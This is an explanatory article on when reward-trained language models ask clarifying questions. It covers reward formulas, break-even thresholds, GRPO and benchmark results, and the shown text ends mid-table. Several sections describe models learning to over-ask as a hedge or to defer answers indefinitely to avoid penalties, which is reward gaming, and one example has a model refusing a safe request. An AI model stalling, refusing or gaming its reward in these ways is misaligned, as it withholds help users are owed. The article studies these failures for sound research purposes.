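# Clarifying questions as a hedge against being wrong in reward-trained models

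## What does it mean for a model to ask as a hedge?

A clarifying question is a message in which a language model asks the user for information before it answers or acts. Models often have good reason to ask, because they know little about the people who use them. But developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If wrong answers lower the score more than questions do, a model can learn to ask as a hedge, meaning that it asks because asking is safe, whether or not the user needs the question.

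*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user asking about a table of a company's tax assets, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (the past losses that the company can still set against future taxable profit). The table gives an amount for both 2019 and 2018, and the user has not said which year matters. The user means the end of 2019, so the right answer is 73,260.

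The model could pick a year and report its figure, but if the pick is wrong, the user gets a wrong number with no warning. The model could instead ask which year the user means, and the user would type "2019" and get 73,260 one message later. It could reply "I don't know", which avoids misleading the user but doesn't answer the question. Or it could refuse by saying it does not give out financial information, although the request is safe.

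Now suppose the user had written "as of December 31, 2019". The model only has to read off the figure, 73,260. Asking "Which year do you mean?" gains nothing, because the user has already given the year. The question looks obtuse here, but it may come from the same learned habit that made the model look careful when the date was missing.

### Hedging and over-asking

A hedge is a response that a model gives because it avoids the penalty for being wrong, not because it serves the user better. For a trained model, this means that the reward made the response more likely during training because the response avoided that penalty. The direct way to check is to change the reward, retrain from the same starting point and see whether the clarifying questions go away.

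In everyday use, "hedging" also means wording a claim cautiously. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, uses the word in this sense when it ranks a "hedged right answer" below a confident right one. "The amount was probably 73,260" is hedged in this way, but it is still an answer that a grader can mark.

Over-asking is asking a question when the reply helps the user less than the question burdens them. This definition depends only on the effect on the user, not on how the model was trained. To value the reply, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use expected regret, a quantity from decision theory that measures how much someone loses, on average, by acting now instead of acting with full information. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user means 2019, and that a right figure is worth 1 to the user and a wrong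 one 0. Guessing 2019 then has an expected regret of 0.2, which is the most any reply can be worth. If the interruption sets the user back by 0.05 on the same scale, the question is worth asking. Once the user has stated the year, the regret is zero and any question about the year is over-asking.

Their model also allows for an exhaustive answer, which in the accounts example means giving both figures, so ambiguity alone doesn't settle whether to ask. If having to find the right line out of two carries a penalty of 0.02 for the user, the regret of the best available answer drops to 0.02, and asking a question with a penalty of 0.05 is over-asking even though the request is ambiguous. If the table covered thirty years, the list would be a nuisance and asking would make sense again.

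OpenAI takes a similar position. The Model Spec tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and warns that trivial questions may waste the user's time. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume New York and say so; asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model may ask which team they mean, and the violation is to give the San Francisco roster when no context points to that team. The examples aren't quite parallel, because the model invites a correction in the approved Rochester answer but not in the rejected Giants answer. One could fairly argue that a guess with such an invitation would be acceptable for the Giants too.

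People who grade transcripts need criteria they can check. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks from which the testers have removed some details. Its grading instructions flag repeated questions, questions about information the task already contains, and agents that ask three or more questions for little improvement in performance. A grader can apply all of these criteria without knowing how the model came to ask.

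Hedging can occur without over-asking, and vice versa. If the user leaves out the year and a model asks for it only because training punished wrong answers, the question is a hedge, but it helps the user. If the user has stated the year and the model asks anyway because its instructions urge it to clarify, its training examples were full of questions, or it overlooked the date, it is over-asking without hedging. A reward can also cause needless questions for reasons other than avoiding a penalty for wrong answers. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) adds to the task score a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, and a model that asked needless questions to raise that rating would not be avoiding a penalty. Counting needless questions can therefore show that a model over-asks, but identifying a hedge requires comparing models trained with different rewards.

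### Abstention and over-refusal

Abstention is declining to answer because the model does not know. The standard example is "I don't know", which comes first in the instructions for the grading model in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of abstention. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request as if it were unsafe. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that a model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, and refuses for safety when answering would do harm, even if it is able to answer.

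Other work defines abstention more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats refusal over potential harm as one form of abstention. *AbstentionBench* also counts pointing out a problem in the user's question, which would include a reply such as "the table has two years". The narrow senses are more useful for a comparison with asking, because the responses affect the user differently. A user who is told "I don't know" knows to look the figure up, while a user who is refused learns, wrongly, that it was improper to want it. A user who is asked a question can still get the right figure by answering.

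### How reward training works

An episode is one whole training conversation, from the request to the final answer or the turn limit. In the set-up that Li and colleagues use, the model can reason privately, ask a question or answer, and an answer ends the episode. Training takes too many conversations for people to reply to each question, so a program called a user simulator, usually another language model, plays the user. In this set-up, the simulator receives what the user really meant ("as of December 31, 2019"). It must keep replies under 20 words, supply only the detail that the question asks for, push back on vague questions and never give a number from the table. The last rule matters because if the simulator gave the number 73,260, any question would earn the model a reward.

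The simulated user's intended meaning also has to vary, or the model could learn that the answer is always 2019. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the training program picks one interpretation of the request at random and shows it to the simulated user.

A rollout is one sampled attempt by the model at an episode. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a guess in one rollout and a question in another. At the end, the program gives the rollout an outcome reward, a score that usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a simple version for a game in which the model must work out which object in a shop the user means. A correct answer adds 1, a wrong answer subtracts 1 (the wrong-answer penalty,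 *w*), and each question subtracts 0.1 (the question penalty, *c*). Whether numbers like these favour asking depends on the model's chance of being right with and without the user's reply, and simple algebra gives the break-even point.

The training algorithm then uses the scores to change the model. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and by 2025 it had become the "workhorse" of reasoning training (*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*). The older method, PPO, trained a second network to predict how well the model would do and judged each rollout against that prediction. GRPO drops that network and instead compares a group of rollouts sampled for the same prompt. It calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then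 dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Here is a group of four for the request without a year, scored with the shop game's reward. The average reward is 0.45. The standard deviation is 0.838 if we divide by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).

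| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses 2019, correct | 1 | +0.55 | +0.66 |
| Guesses 2018, wrong | −1 | −1.45 | −1.73 |
| Asks which year, then correct | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.54 |
| Asks which year, then correct | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.54 |

The lucky guess scores higher than either question. Asking scores higher on average only because guesses can also be wrong. The two questions average +0.54, and the two guesses average −0.54.

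The division has a less obvious effect when the user has stated the year. Suppose that two rollouts answer at once and earn 1, and two ask a pointless question, then answer correctly and earn 0.9. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In the table, the gap of 0.1 between a lucky guess and a question became about 0.12 after division, which was tiny compared with the penalty for an error. In this group, the same gap becomes 2. The effect of the penalty for asking a question therefore depends on the other rewards in the group.

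If all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO has nothing to compare, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that such a group produces no update. GRPO also can't reward a behaviour that never appears in the rollouts, so if all four guess, the group contains no evidence about what reward a question would have received.

Many versions of the algorithm include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy, usually of its starting version. Shao and colleagues explain that in the older method the penalty limits over-optimization, in which a model becomes very good at getting high scores from an imperfect scorer. Many implementations of GRPO now set the penalty to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, and the recipe in *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration. The penalty doesn't distinguish useful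 questions from useless ones, so it holds a model that seldom asked questions close to that behavior, whether or not asking more would help. Without the penalty, the reward can move the model further from its starting behavior.

### Why a question is harder to score than an answer

A grader can check an answer such as 73,260 against the table as soon as the model gives it, but a clarifying question such as "Which year do you mean?" is neither right nor wrong. The downside of asking is known immediately, while the question's value, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy put it, shows up only in the reward for the answer it leads to.

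Much training has scored a model's next message without regard to what follows. To collect human preferences, developers usually have raters read a conversation and rank several candidates for that message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the job unfinished. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding single replies reduces the incentive to clarify. Such scoring pushes models towards asking too few questions. For asking to be a worthwhile hedge, the reward generally has to cover more of the conversation than the question itself.

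As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose simulating the rest of the conversation. Simulated users with different meanings in mind reply to the question, the model answers each of them, and the question is scored by the share of users who get what they wanted. In the accounts example, with one simulated user for each year, a direct answer of 73,260 satisfies one of the two users, while a good question can satisfy both. If the request states the year, the question and the direct answer tie, and ties go to the direct answer. Wu and colleagues use a similar method for longer conversations. They simulate several possible continuations of a reply and average the scores, stopping after a set number of turns to save computation.

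Simulating the rest of a conversation shows which opening leads to a better end, but not which part of a long conversation was responsible. The wording of a question matters too. In a version of the accounts example from Li and colleagues, the model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeats the original request, and the model answers 131,028, which is wrong. When the model asks which period the user means, the user gives the year and the model finds the right figure. Basic GRPO also doesn't separate good questions from bad ones within a rollout, since it gives every token the same advantage. If a model asks for the year, then asks whether the user would like the figure in dollars, and then answers correctly, the pointless question gets the same credit as the useful one.

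Designers also have to decide how to reward an episode that ends without an answer. A model can avoid having an answer scored by asking questions until it reaches the turn limit, or by closing the conversation without giving a figure. Both are forms of deferral. If an unfinished episode scores 0 and a wrong answer scores -1, a model that is likely to be wrong does better by never answering. This holds even when the user has stated the year, because asking a question can then improve the model's reward without getting any information.

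## When does a reward make asking pay better than answering?

A reward favours asking when the user's reply raises the expected reward for the answer by more than the penalty for the question. The improvement in accuracy needed depends on the penalty for errors. The break-even points below are an original derivation, not a published result. As before, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer deducts *w* and each question deducts *c*. The model's chance of being right is *p* if it answers now and *q* if it answers after the user's reply.

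### The break-even point for asking

A model that answers now earns 1 with probability *p* and loses *w* the rest of the time. Its average reward is

*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *w*)*p* − *w*

A model that asks first and then answers has *q* in place of *p*, and pays for the question:

(1 + *w*)*q* − *w* − *c*

Both expressions contain −*w*, so it cancels, and asking pays better when

*q* − *p* > *c* / (1 + *w*)

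Turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 1 + *w*, because the model gains the 1 and avoids losing the *w*. As *w* grows, a smaller improvement is enough to pay for a question. With a question cost of 0.1, the numbers are:

| Wrong-answer penalty (*w*) | Improvement needed | If the reply settles everything, ask below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 90% confidence |
| 1 | 5 points | 95% confidence |
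| 4 | 2 points | 98% confidence |

The middle row has the same values as the shop game of Khebour and Krishnaswamy. The last column sets *q* to 1. In the accounts example, if 80% of users who leave out the year mean 2019, a reply raises the model's chance of being right by 20 percentage points, and all three rewards favour asking. If 97% of them mean 2019, only the reward with a penalty of 4 favours asking.

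"Confidence" here means how often the model's guesses are right, which may differ from how sure the model sounds. The model doesn't have to calculate the break-even point, because training makes whichever behaviour earns more reward more common. This moves the model toward the break-even point, but training may stop well short of it.

The table also shows which questions the penalty adds. With no penalty, a question has to improve the answer by 10 points before asking earns more reward than answering. With a penalty of 4, questions that improve the answer by between 2 and 10 points also earn more. A model that learns to ask these additional questions does so because they avoid the penalty, which makes them hedges, though many may still be worth the user's time.

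If the reply settles everything, the rule becomes (1 + *w*)(1 − *p*) > *c*. The left side is what Tsvilodub and colleagues call expected regret, measured in units of reward. If the model needs several questions, their penalties add up, so three questions at *w* = 1 must bring a total improvement of 15 points.

In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) train a model on a similar rule. The model talks to people who have repeated false health claims, and it can either probe for the person's real concern or give its correction. The reward favors a probe when the expected improvement in the quality of the correction exceeds *c* times the number of questions asked so far, so later questions must improve the correction more than early ones. They point out that without this penalty, the reward would encourage questions that bring arbitrarily small improvements. The break-even formula gives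 the same result, since the improvement needed is zero when *c* = 0.

### Why a useless question normally loses

If the reply can't affect the model's chance of being right, then *q* equals *p* and the improvement is zero. That is less than *c*/(1 + *w*) whenever *c* is positive, however large the penalty. For example, if a model will misread the table 60% of the time whatever the user tells it, and the penalty is 100, its expected reward is −59.6 if it answers now and −59.7 if it asks a question first.

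*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that hearing a user's reply can't make an assistant do worse on average. After the reply, the assistant can either keep the action it thought best before asking or use the new information to pick a better one. But the reply is worth nothing if the assistant would take the same action whatever the user said. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and that the question changes only what the assistant knows. Real models can update incorrectly, so a confusing reply might leave them worse off.

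A question can therefore resolve an ambiguity and still be useless. If the company had reported 73,260 in both years, asking for the year would clarify what the user meant without changing the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their program, REVOIR, asks only when the reply is expected to improve the final answer enough to justify asking. They compared it with a version that asks in order to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. On a set of ambiguous questions, with a small Llama model and a simulated user, REVOIR reached its best correctness score of 0.553 with about 5.6 questions per conversation. The other version asked up to nine, and its best score was slightly lower, at just under 0.54.

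If every episode ends with a scored answer, a penalty for wrong answers doesn't by itself reward the model for asking questions it can predict will be useless. If the model learns to ask them, some other part of the training must reward them.

Asking can score better than answering when questions themselves earn reward. In *When and What to Ask (2026)*, a question earns 0.8 if it targets at least one missing detail and 1.0 if it covers them all. A question that targets none of them loses 0.8, but an answer before the last turn loses 2.0, so until then even a pointless question scores better than an answer. The reward is for requests that lack details the answer needs, so asking is usually right during training. But a model that carried the habit over to complete requests would ask unnecessary questions.

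The simulated user can also give away the answer, though Li and colleagues forbid theirs to do so. For example, the model might read the table correctly 90% of the time when the user has stated the year. If the simulated user then replies "73,260" to any question, *q* rises to 1, and this 10-point improvement is twice what a penalty of 1 requires. A real user who asks for the figure presumably doesn't know it, so the same question would achieve nothing outside training.

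Even without either flaw, a model may ask needless questions if it can't tell which requests are ambiguous. *p* and *q* are then averages over all the requests that look alike to it. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real requests to chatbots and found that more than 23% lacked important information. Suppose a guess is right half the time on those requests and always right on the rest, and that asking one question always leads to the right answer. Asking every time then raises accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. This beats never asking, even with no penalty for errors, although 77% of the questions are useless.

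A model that could tell ambiguous requests from clear ones would get more reward by asking only when needed, so the reward favours learning the difference. But at *w* = 4, a needless question lowers the model's reward by only 0.1, while failing to ask about an ambiguous request lowers it by 2.4 on average. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by asking whenever there is more than a 4% chance that the request is ambiguous.

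### When the question replaces the answer

The remaining way to make useless questions pay is to let the episode end without a scored answer. If an unfinished episode scores 0, then a model that asks one question and never answers gets −*c*. This is better than answering now when −*c* > (1 + *w*)*p* − *w*, which rearranges to

*p* < (*w* − *c*) / (1 + *w*)

With a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question, asking has a higher expected reward than answering when confidence is below 45% at *w* = 1 and below 78% at *w* = 4. At *w* = 0, asking is never better, because a wrong answer carries no penalty and a guess might be right. Without the penalty for asking, the formula becomes *w*/(1 + *w*), which is C. K. Chow's classic threshold for abstaining.

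The user's reply doesn't appear in this formula, so the model gains most from deferral on hard requests rather than unclear ones. Suppose the user has stated the year but wants a calculation that the model gets right only 40% of the time. At *w* = 1, the expected reward is −0.2 for answering now, −0.3 for asking before answering, and −0.1 for asking and never answering. The reward is therefore highest for a question whose only purpose is to avoid the calculation.

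If the request were only ambiguous, and a reply would make the model certain, asking and then answering would be worth 0.9 and the model would have no reason to defer. In general, once a model has asked, it gains by leaving the episode unfinished only if its chance of being right after the reply is still below *w*/(1 + *w*). That threshold is 50% at *w* = 1 and 80% at *w* = 4.

Raising the deduction per question does little to prevent deferral when the penalty for a wrong answer is large. If the model has to ask three questions to reach the turn limit, deferral at *w* = 4 scores better than answering below 74% confidence instead of 78%. The score for an unfinished episode matters much more. If it is no higher than the score for a wrong answer, deferral can't score better than answering, because even a wrong answer does at least as well and avoids the deduction for asking. *When and What to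 Ask* uses a reward of this kind, subtracting 2.0 if the model is still asking on the last turn and 1.0 for a wrong answer.

### The tiger problem

*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the same choices with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the right door scores 10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1, but it hears the tiger on the correct side only 85% of the time.

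With no information, the agent has an even chance of either outcome, so opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. It now believes with 85% probability that the tiger is there, so opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is better than −45 but still negative.

Suppose the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left a second time. The chance of two correct sounds is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the chance of two mistaken ones is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The probability that the tiger is on the left is therefore 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 97%. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is now about 9.7 − 3.0 = 6.7, or 4.7 after subtracting 2 for listening twice.

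A third listen is worth something only if the agent can go on listening after a contradictory sound. If it hears the tiger on the left again, it will open the right-hand door. If it hears the tiger on the right, its belief that the tiger is on the left falls back to 85%, and the right-hand door is still the better choice. An agent that had to open a door straight afterwards would therefore lose 1 point of reward for information that couldn't change its choice.

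Kaelbling and colleagues also consider a version that repeats forever, in which the tiger is placed at random again after the agent opens a door, and later rewards count for less. The best policy in this version is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, the difference must be five. Less reliable replies can therefore justify more questions, at least when a mistake is penalized this heavily.

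The problem also includes a pure case of deferral, which occurs when the agent has only one action left and so can't use anything it hears. Listening is still the best choice unless the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because listening has a reward of −1 while opening the wrong door has a reward of −100. The deferral formula gives the same threshold. Dividing all the rewards by 10 gives *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.1, and (10 − 0.1)/11 = 0.9. An observer who saw only this last step might think the agent was listening to gather information, when it was listening to avoid the risk of opening a door.

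### Doing nothing, asking and acting

The tiger agent can delay its choice, but it has no reason to leave both doors shut for good. Software assistants often have a reason to do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this, and LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking.

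Horvitz assigns each option two utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. The expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by the probability. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

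LookOut would ask only when the probability is between 27% and 78%. It would do nothing below that range and open the calendar above it. If questions annoyed the user enough to lower the middle row to 0.6 and 0.3, asking would never be the best option, and LookOut would switch from doing nothing to opening the calendar at 50%.

The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window matters less on a large screen. Raising the utility of an unwanted window from 0 to 0.3 would lower the upper threshold from 78% to 67%. The threshold should rise when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then. *Proactive Service Agents (2026)* treats Horvitz's three-way choice as one case of a more general threshold rule, which does not assume that asking, assisting and acting always have a natural order.

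When every training episode ends with a scored answer, a language model's only options are "ask" and "act". Giving 0 to an unfinished episode adds a "do nothing" option. This option makes sense for LookOut, because most emails don't call for an appointment and the right response is to leave the user alone. But a user who asks for a figure from a table wants an answer, so a reward that makes silence attractive misrepresents what that user wants.

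Paek and Horvitz (2000) extended the approach to spoken conversation in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*. One of their systems played a receptionist on Microsoft's campus. When a visitor asked clearly for Fred Smith, the system offered to call him. When another visitor mentioned a friend on the third floor, the speech recogniser garbled the sentence. The most likely interpretation had a probability of only about one half, so the system asked the visitor to repeat the sentence.

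They also made the value of a question depend on how the conversation had gone. In one example, a program for controlling slides keeps getting the user's intention wrong and asking for confirmation. After the third turn, troubleshooting has a higher expected utility than asking again, and if that fails, the system apologises and stops. A fixed penalty per question doesn't have this effect because it stays the same however many questions the system has asked.

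### Over-asking as a wrong price

A reward penalizes the model for wrong answers (*w*) and for questions (*c*). Over-asking happens when these penalties make a question worthwhile for the model but not for the user. A question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than *c*/(1 + *w*). This threshold can be calculated once with the reward's penalties and once with values that reflect how much wrong answers and questions actually burden the user. If the reward's threshold is lower, the needless questions are those whose improvement falls between the two.

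Suppose the reward has *w* = 4 and *c* = 0.1, so asking raises the model's expected reward if it makes a correct answer more than 2 percentage points more likely. Suppose also that a wrong figure harms the user as much as a right one helps, and that each question reduces the user's benefit by 0.1. Asking then helps the user only if it makes a correct answer more than 5 points more likely. If the user's reply always settles what they meant, the model asks needlessly when its confidence is between 95% and 98%. For example, asking about the request where 97% of users mean 2019 raises the model's expected reward by 0.05 but leaves the user worse off by 0.04. At 92% confidence, asking would still be a hedge, because a reward without the penalty for wrong answers would not favour it, but it would benefit the user.

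A busier user might lose 0.4 from each question. This user's threshold is 20 points, so questions are needless when the model's confidence is between 80% and 98%. The share of needless questions depends on the requests. If the model's confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, about 6% of its questions would be needless for the patient user and about 38% for the busy one.

A reward can also make a model ask too little. For someone about to file a tax return, a wrong figure might do 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. This user would want the model to ask even if that raised its chance of being right by only half a percentage point, but a model trained with *w* = 4 would answer without asking when its confidence was between 98% and 99.5%.

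The question cost *c* and the penalty *w* affect the choice between asking and answering only through the ratio *c*/(1 + *w*). A developer who raises the penalty from 1 to 4 can keep the threshold at 5 points by raising the question cost from 0.1 to 0.25. The higher question cost barely reduces deferral, which at *w* = 4 would earn more reward than answering below 75% confidence instead of 78%, so deferral needs a different fix.

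It would be better still to let users set the penalties for questions and errors. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or simply choose the two thresholds, and Horvitz observes that a choice of threshold implies a set of utilities. Likewise, if a trained model asks whenever it is less than 98% sure, and replies always settle its uncertainty, it behaves as if avoiding one error were worth 50 questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have users state how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and REVOIR penalizes anything beyond that. Herlihy and colleagues use response length as a rough measure of the mental effort a response demands. They argue that a chatbot could get closest to what the user wants by asking without limit, but that it would be "completely irrational" for the user to go along with this.

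Training can also penalize errors too heavily by treating the first answer as final. Paek and Horvitz note that people in conversation may weigh the burden of asking now against the burden of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Suppose the user can reply "No, I meant 2018" and then get the right figure, at a loss of *r*. A wrong answer now loses *r* instead of 1 + *w*, so asking is better only when (1 − *p*)*r* > *c*. With *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, the model should ask only when its confidence is below 50%. If training instead ended the episode at the first answer, with *w* = 1, the model would learn to ask whenever its confidence was below 95%.

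A user can correct a wrong answer only if they notice the mistake. Someone who receives the 2018 figure without a label may be unable to tell that it is wrong, and then the error is final, as the reward is calculated as if it always were. Stating the year with the figure lets the user catch the mistake, which makes it safer to answer without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated user can correct answers. With the small Llama model, REVOIR relied on corrections and needed only two to four questions and corrections combined. Its answers were slightly better than when its first answer was final. None of the other methods they tested reduced its total when the user could correct answers. One method, which kept asking until it was sufficiently certain what the user meant, went from about four questions when the first answer was final to a combined total of twelve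 questions and corrections.

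## Do reward-trained models in fact ask too much?

Some do, but others ask too little. In the experiments so far, over-asking has mostly come from rewards that gave high scores to the questions themselves. When the reward depended on correct answers and penalized each question, trained models tended to answer too early, even where another question would have raised their expected reward. None of these experiments lowered the penalty for wrong answers and retrained the model to see whether the needless questions went away. So the experiments provide fair evidence that a reward can cause over-asking, but not yet that the extra questions are hedges against being wrong.

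### Why single-reply labels teach guessing

Training on ratings of single replies pushes models towards guessing, as Zhang and colleagues suspected. In the accounts example, suppose 80% of raters have 2019 in mind when they read the request without a year. Each rater compares the 2019 figure, "73,260", with "Which year do you mean?" and prefers the figure only if it is for the year they had in mind. The guess then wins 80% of the comparisons.

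Developers often turn such labels into a reward with a Bradley–Terry model (described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). A network gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other. An 80% win rate for the guess corresponds to a score 1.39 higher than the question's. The shop game's reward instead favours the question, which earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.6 for the guess.

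The labels rank a question above a wrong figure, but they don't record how much harm the wrong figure did. A model trained on them does best to guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Under the shop game's reward, that threshold is 95%.

### When the reward pays for questions

*When and What to Ask* tests a reward that pushes in the opposite direction. Its benchmark, AskBench, adapts existing exam questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In 400 test items, a language model has removed important details or made them vague, and listed what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. Another 400 items keep all the details but add a false claim, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin secretion.

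A second language model plays the user and judges the result. The model under test has three turns and must answer on the last one. A question counts as redundant if the model asks it after everything on the item's list has been dealt with.

The researchers trained one copy of a small Qwen model on incomplete requests and another on requests with false claims. They used the reward described earlier, under which even a pointless question scores better than an early answer. Every training request had one of these two flaws, so neither model was trained on requests that could be answered straight away.

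| Model | Correct on incomplete requests | Redundant question, incomplete requests | Redundant question, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Starting model, told to ask for missing details | 49.1% | 2.0% | not tested |
| Trained on incomplete requests | 61.5% | 3.0% | 21.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 14.1% | 46.3% |

Both trained models improved a great deal on incomplete requests, although a prompt alone gave more than half of the gain. The model trained on incomplete requests rarely asked redundant questions when details were missing. It asked them mainly on the false-claim items, where the user has already supplied every detail and the model only needs to correct the mistake and answer.

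The extra questions didn't lead to better answers on these items. The model trained on false claims answered 54.8% of them correctly, while the one trained on incomplete requests answered 62.8% correctly and asked fewer than half as many redundant questions.

The reward is a plausible reason for unnecessary questions. In an example conversation, the assistant corrects the claim about metformin, asks whether the user really meant metformin, and answers after the user says yes. It could have corrected the claim and answered in one message, but the reward subtracts 2.0 for answering before the last turn. The published formula also counts the listed items that the latest question targets, even if the conversation has already settled them, so a model could earn the reward twice by asking about the same thing twice.

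#### The eight clear tasks

The researchers also ran the models on IN3, a set of tasks for software agents in which some instructions are vague and others clear. The starting model answered all of the clear tasks directly. The model trained on incomplete requests answered 62.5% of them directly, and the one trained on false claims answered 50%.

These percentages probably rest on only eight clear tasks, since all the published rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, and the rates for vague tasks are multiples of one seventeenth. If so, the trained models asked needlessly on three and four tasks respectively, a difference of one task. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of five out of eight is roughly 24% to 91%. The redundant questions on the 400 false-claim items are much stronger evidence.

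The trained models also asked more often where asking was useful. The starting model asked on 11 of the 17 vague tasks, while one trained model asked on 16 and the other on all 17. If asking on a vague task and answering a clear one both count as correct, the starting model made 19 correct decisions out of 25 and each trained model made 21.

But two thirds of these tasks were vague, which is probably a larger share than in ordinary use. If only 23% of requests were vague, as in the sample that Herlihy and colleagues classified, then at the same rates the starting model would decide correctly 92% of the time and the trained models 70% and 62%. This estimate has all the uncertainty of the eight tasks, but it shows why a model can score better on a benchmark at deciding when to ask and still be more tiresome in practice.

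The habit of asking didn't spread to every kind of complete request. On unaltered questions from MedQA, a medical exam, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6% after training on incomplete requests. The judge would have marked a clarifying question as a wrong answer, so the model asked one on at most 6.4% of the items. An exam question with a list of options makes it obvious that the user wants an answer, which may be less clear from an instruction to a software agent.

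#### Was it the reward?

Other parts of the training could have produced the same behaviour. The researchers trained another copy of the starting model to imitate example conversations about incomplete requests, with no reward. It asked redundant questions on 11.1% of incomplete requests, compared with 3.0% for the model trained with the reward. Examples full of questions can evidently teach over-asking on their own.

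The prompted model in the table, however, was instructed to ask about missing details but to answer if nothing was missing, and it answered all eight clear tasks directly. An invitation to ask was therefore not enough to cause the problem. That leaves some combination of the reward and the one-sided training set. *When and What to Ask* doesn't separate them, because it doesn't test how the results change with the reward values. Training again with complete requests mixed in, and then again with no deduction for early answers, would show which of the two matters.

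What counts as redundant is also somewhat uncertain. On 50 sampled conversations, three judge models agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60% to 80% of the time on which listed details had been covered. The reward for questions and the redundancy rate both depend on the judgments about details.

### When the reward charges for questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop game gives no bonus for asking and deducts 0.1 per question, so a question can only improve the score by improving the answer.

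The episodes come from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping conversations. A user says something like "How highly rated is that one?", and the model gets a list of the objects the user might mean, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions but not their colours. It can ask about one attribute at a time, up to three times, and a scripted user always replies truthfully. For every episode, a program that is given the right object works out how many questions are needed. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need none.

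#### Offers of help that look like questions

The researchers first tested a Qwen model with no training on the game. In the prompt, they told it only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the user. It asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that didn't need one, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous episodes.

The first figure looks like severe over-asking mostly because the researchers counted any reply that ended in a question mark as a question, including one that put a coat in the user's cart and then asked whether there was anything else. On a separate development set, 368 of the model's first replies counted as questions. At least 234 of them were offers or follow-ups of this kind, and only 6 asked which object the user meant.

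An offer of more help isn't a clarifying question, because the model can answer without the reply. The model's developer had already trained it as an assistant, which may explain the habit, but the experiment can't show that it does. The second figure is more informative. Left to itself, the model guessed on most of the requests where it should have asked.

Some simple fixed strategies show what the reward encourages in a model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart:

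| Strategy | Asks when no question is needed | Fails to ask when one is needed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 0.584 |
| Ask only when confidence is low | 0% | 40.2% | 0.646 |
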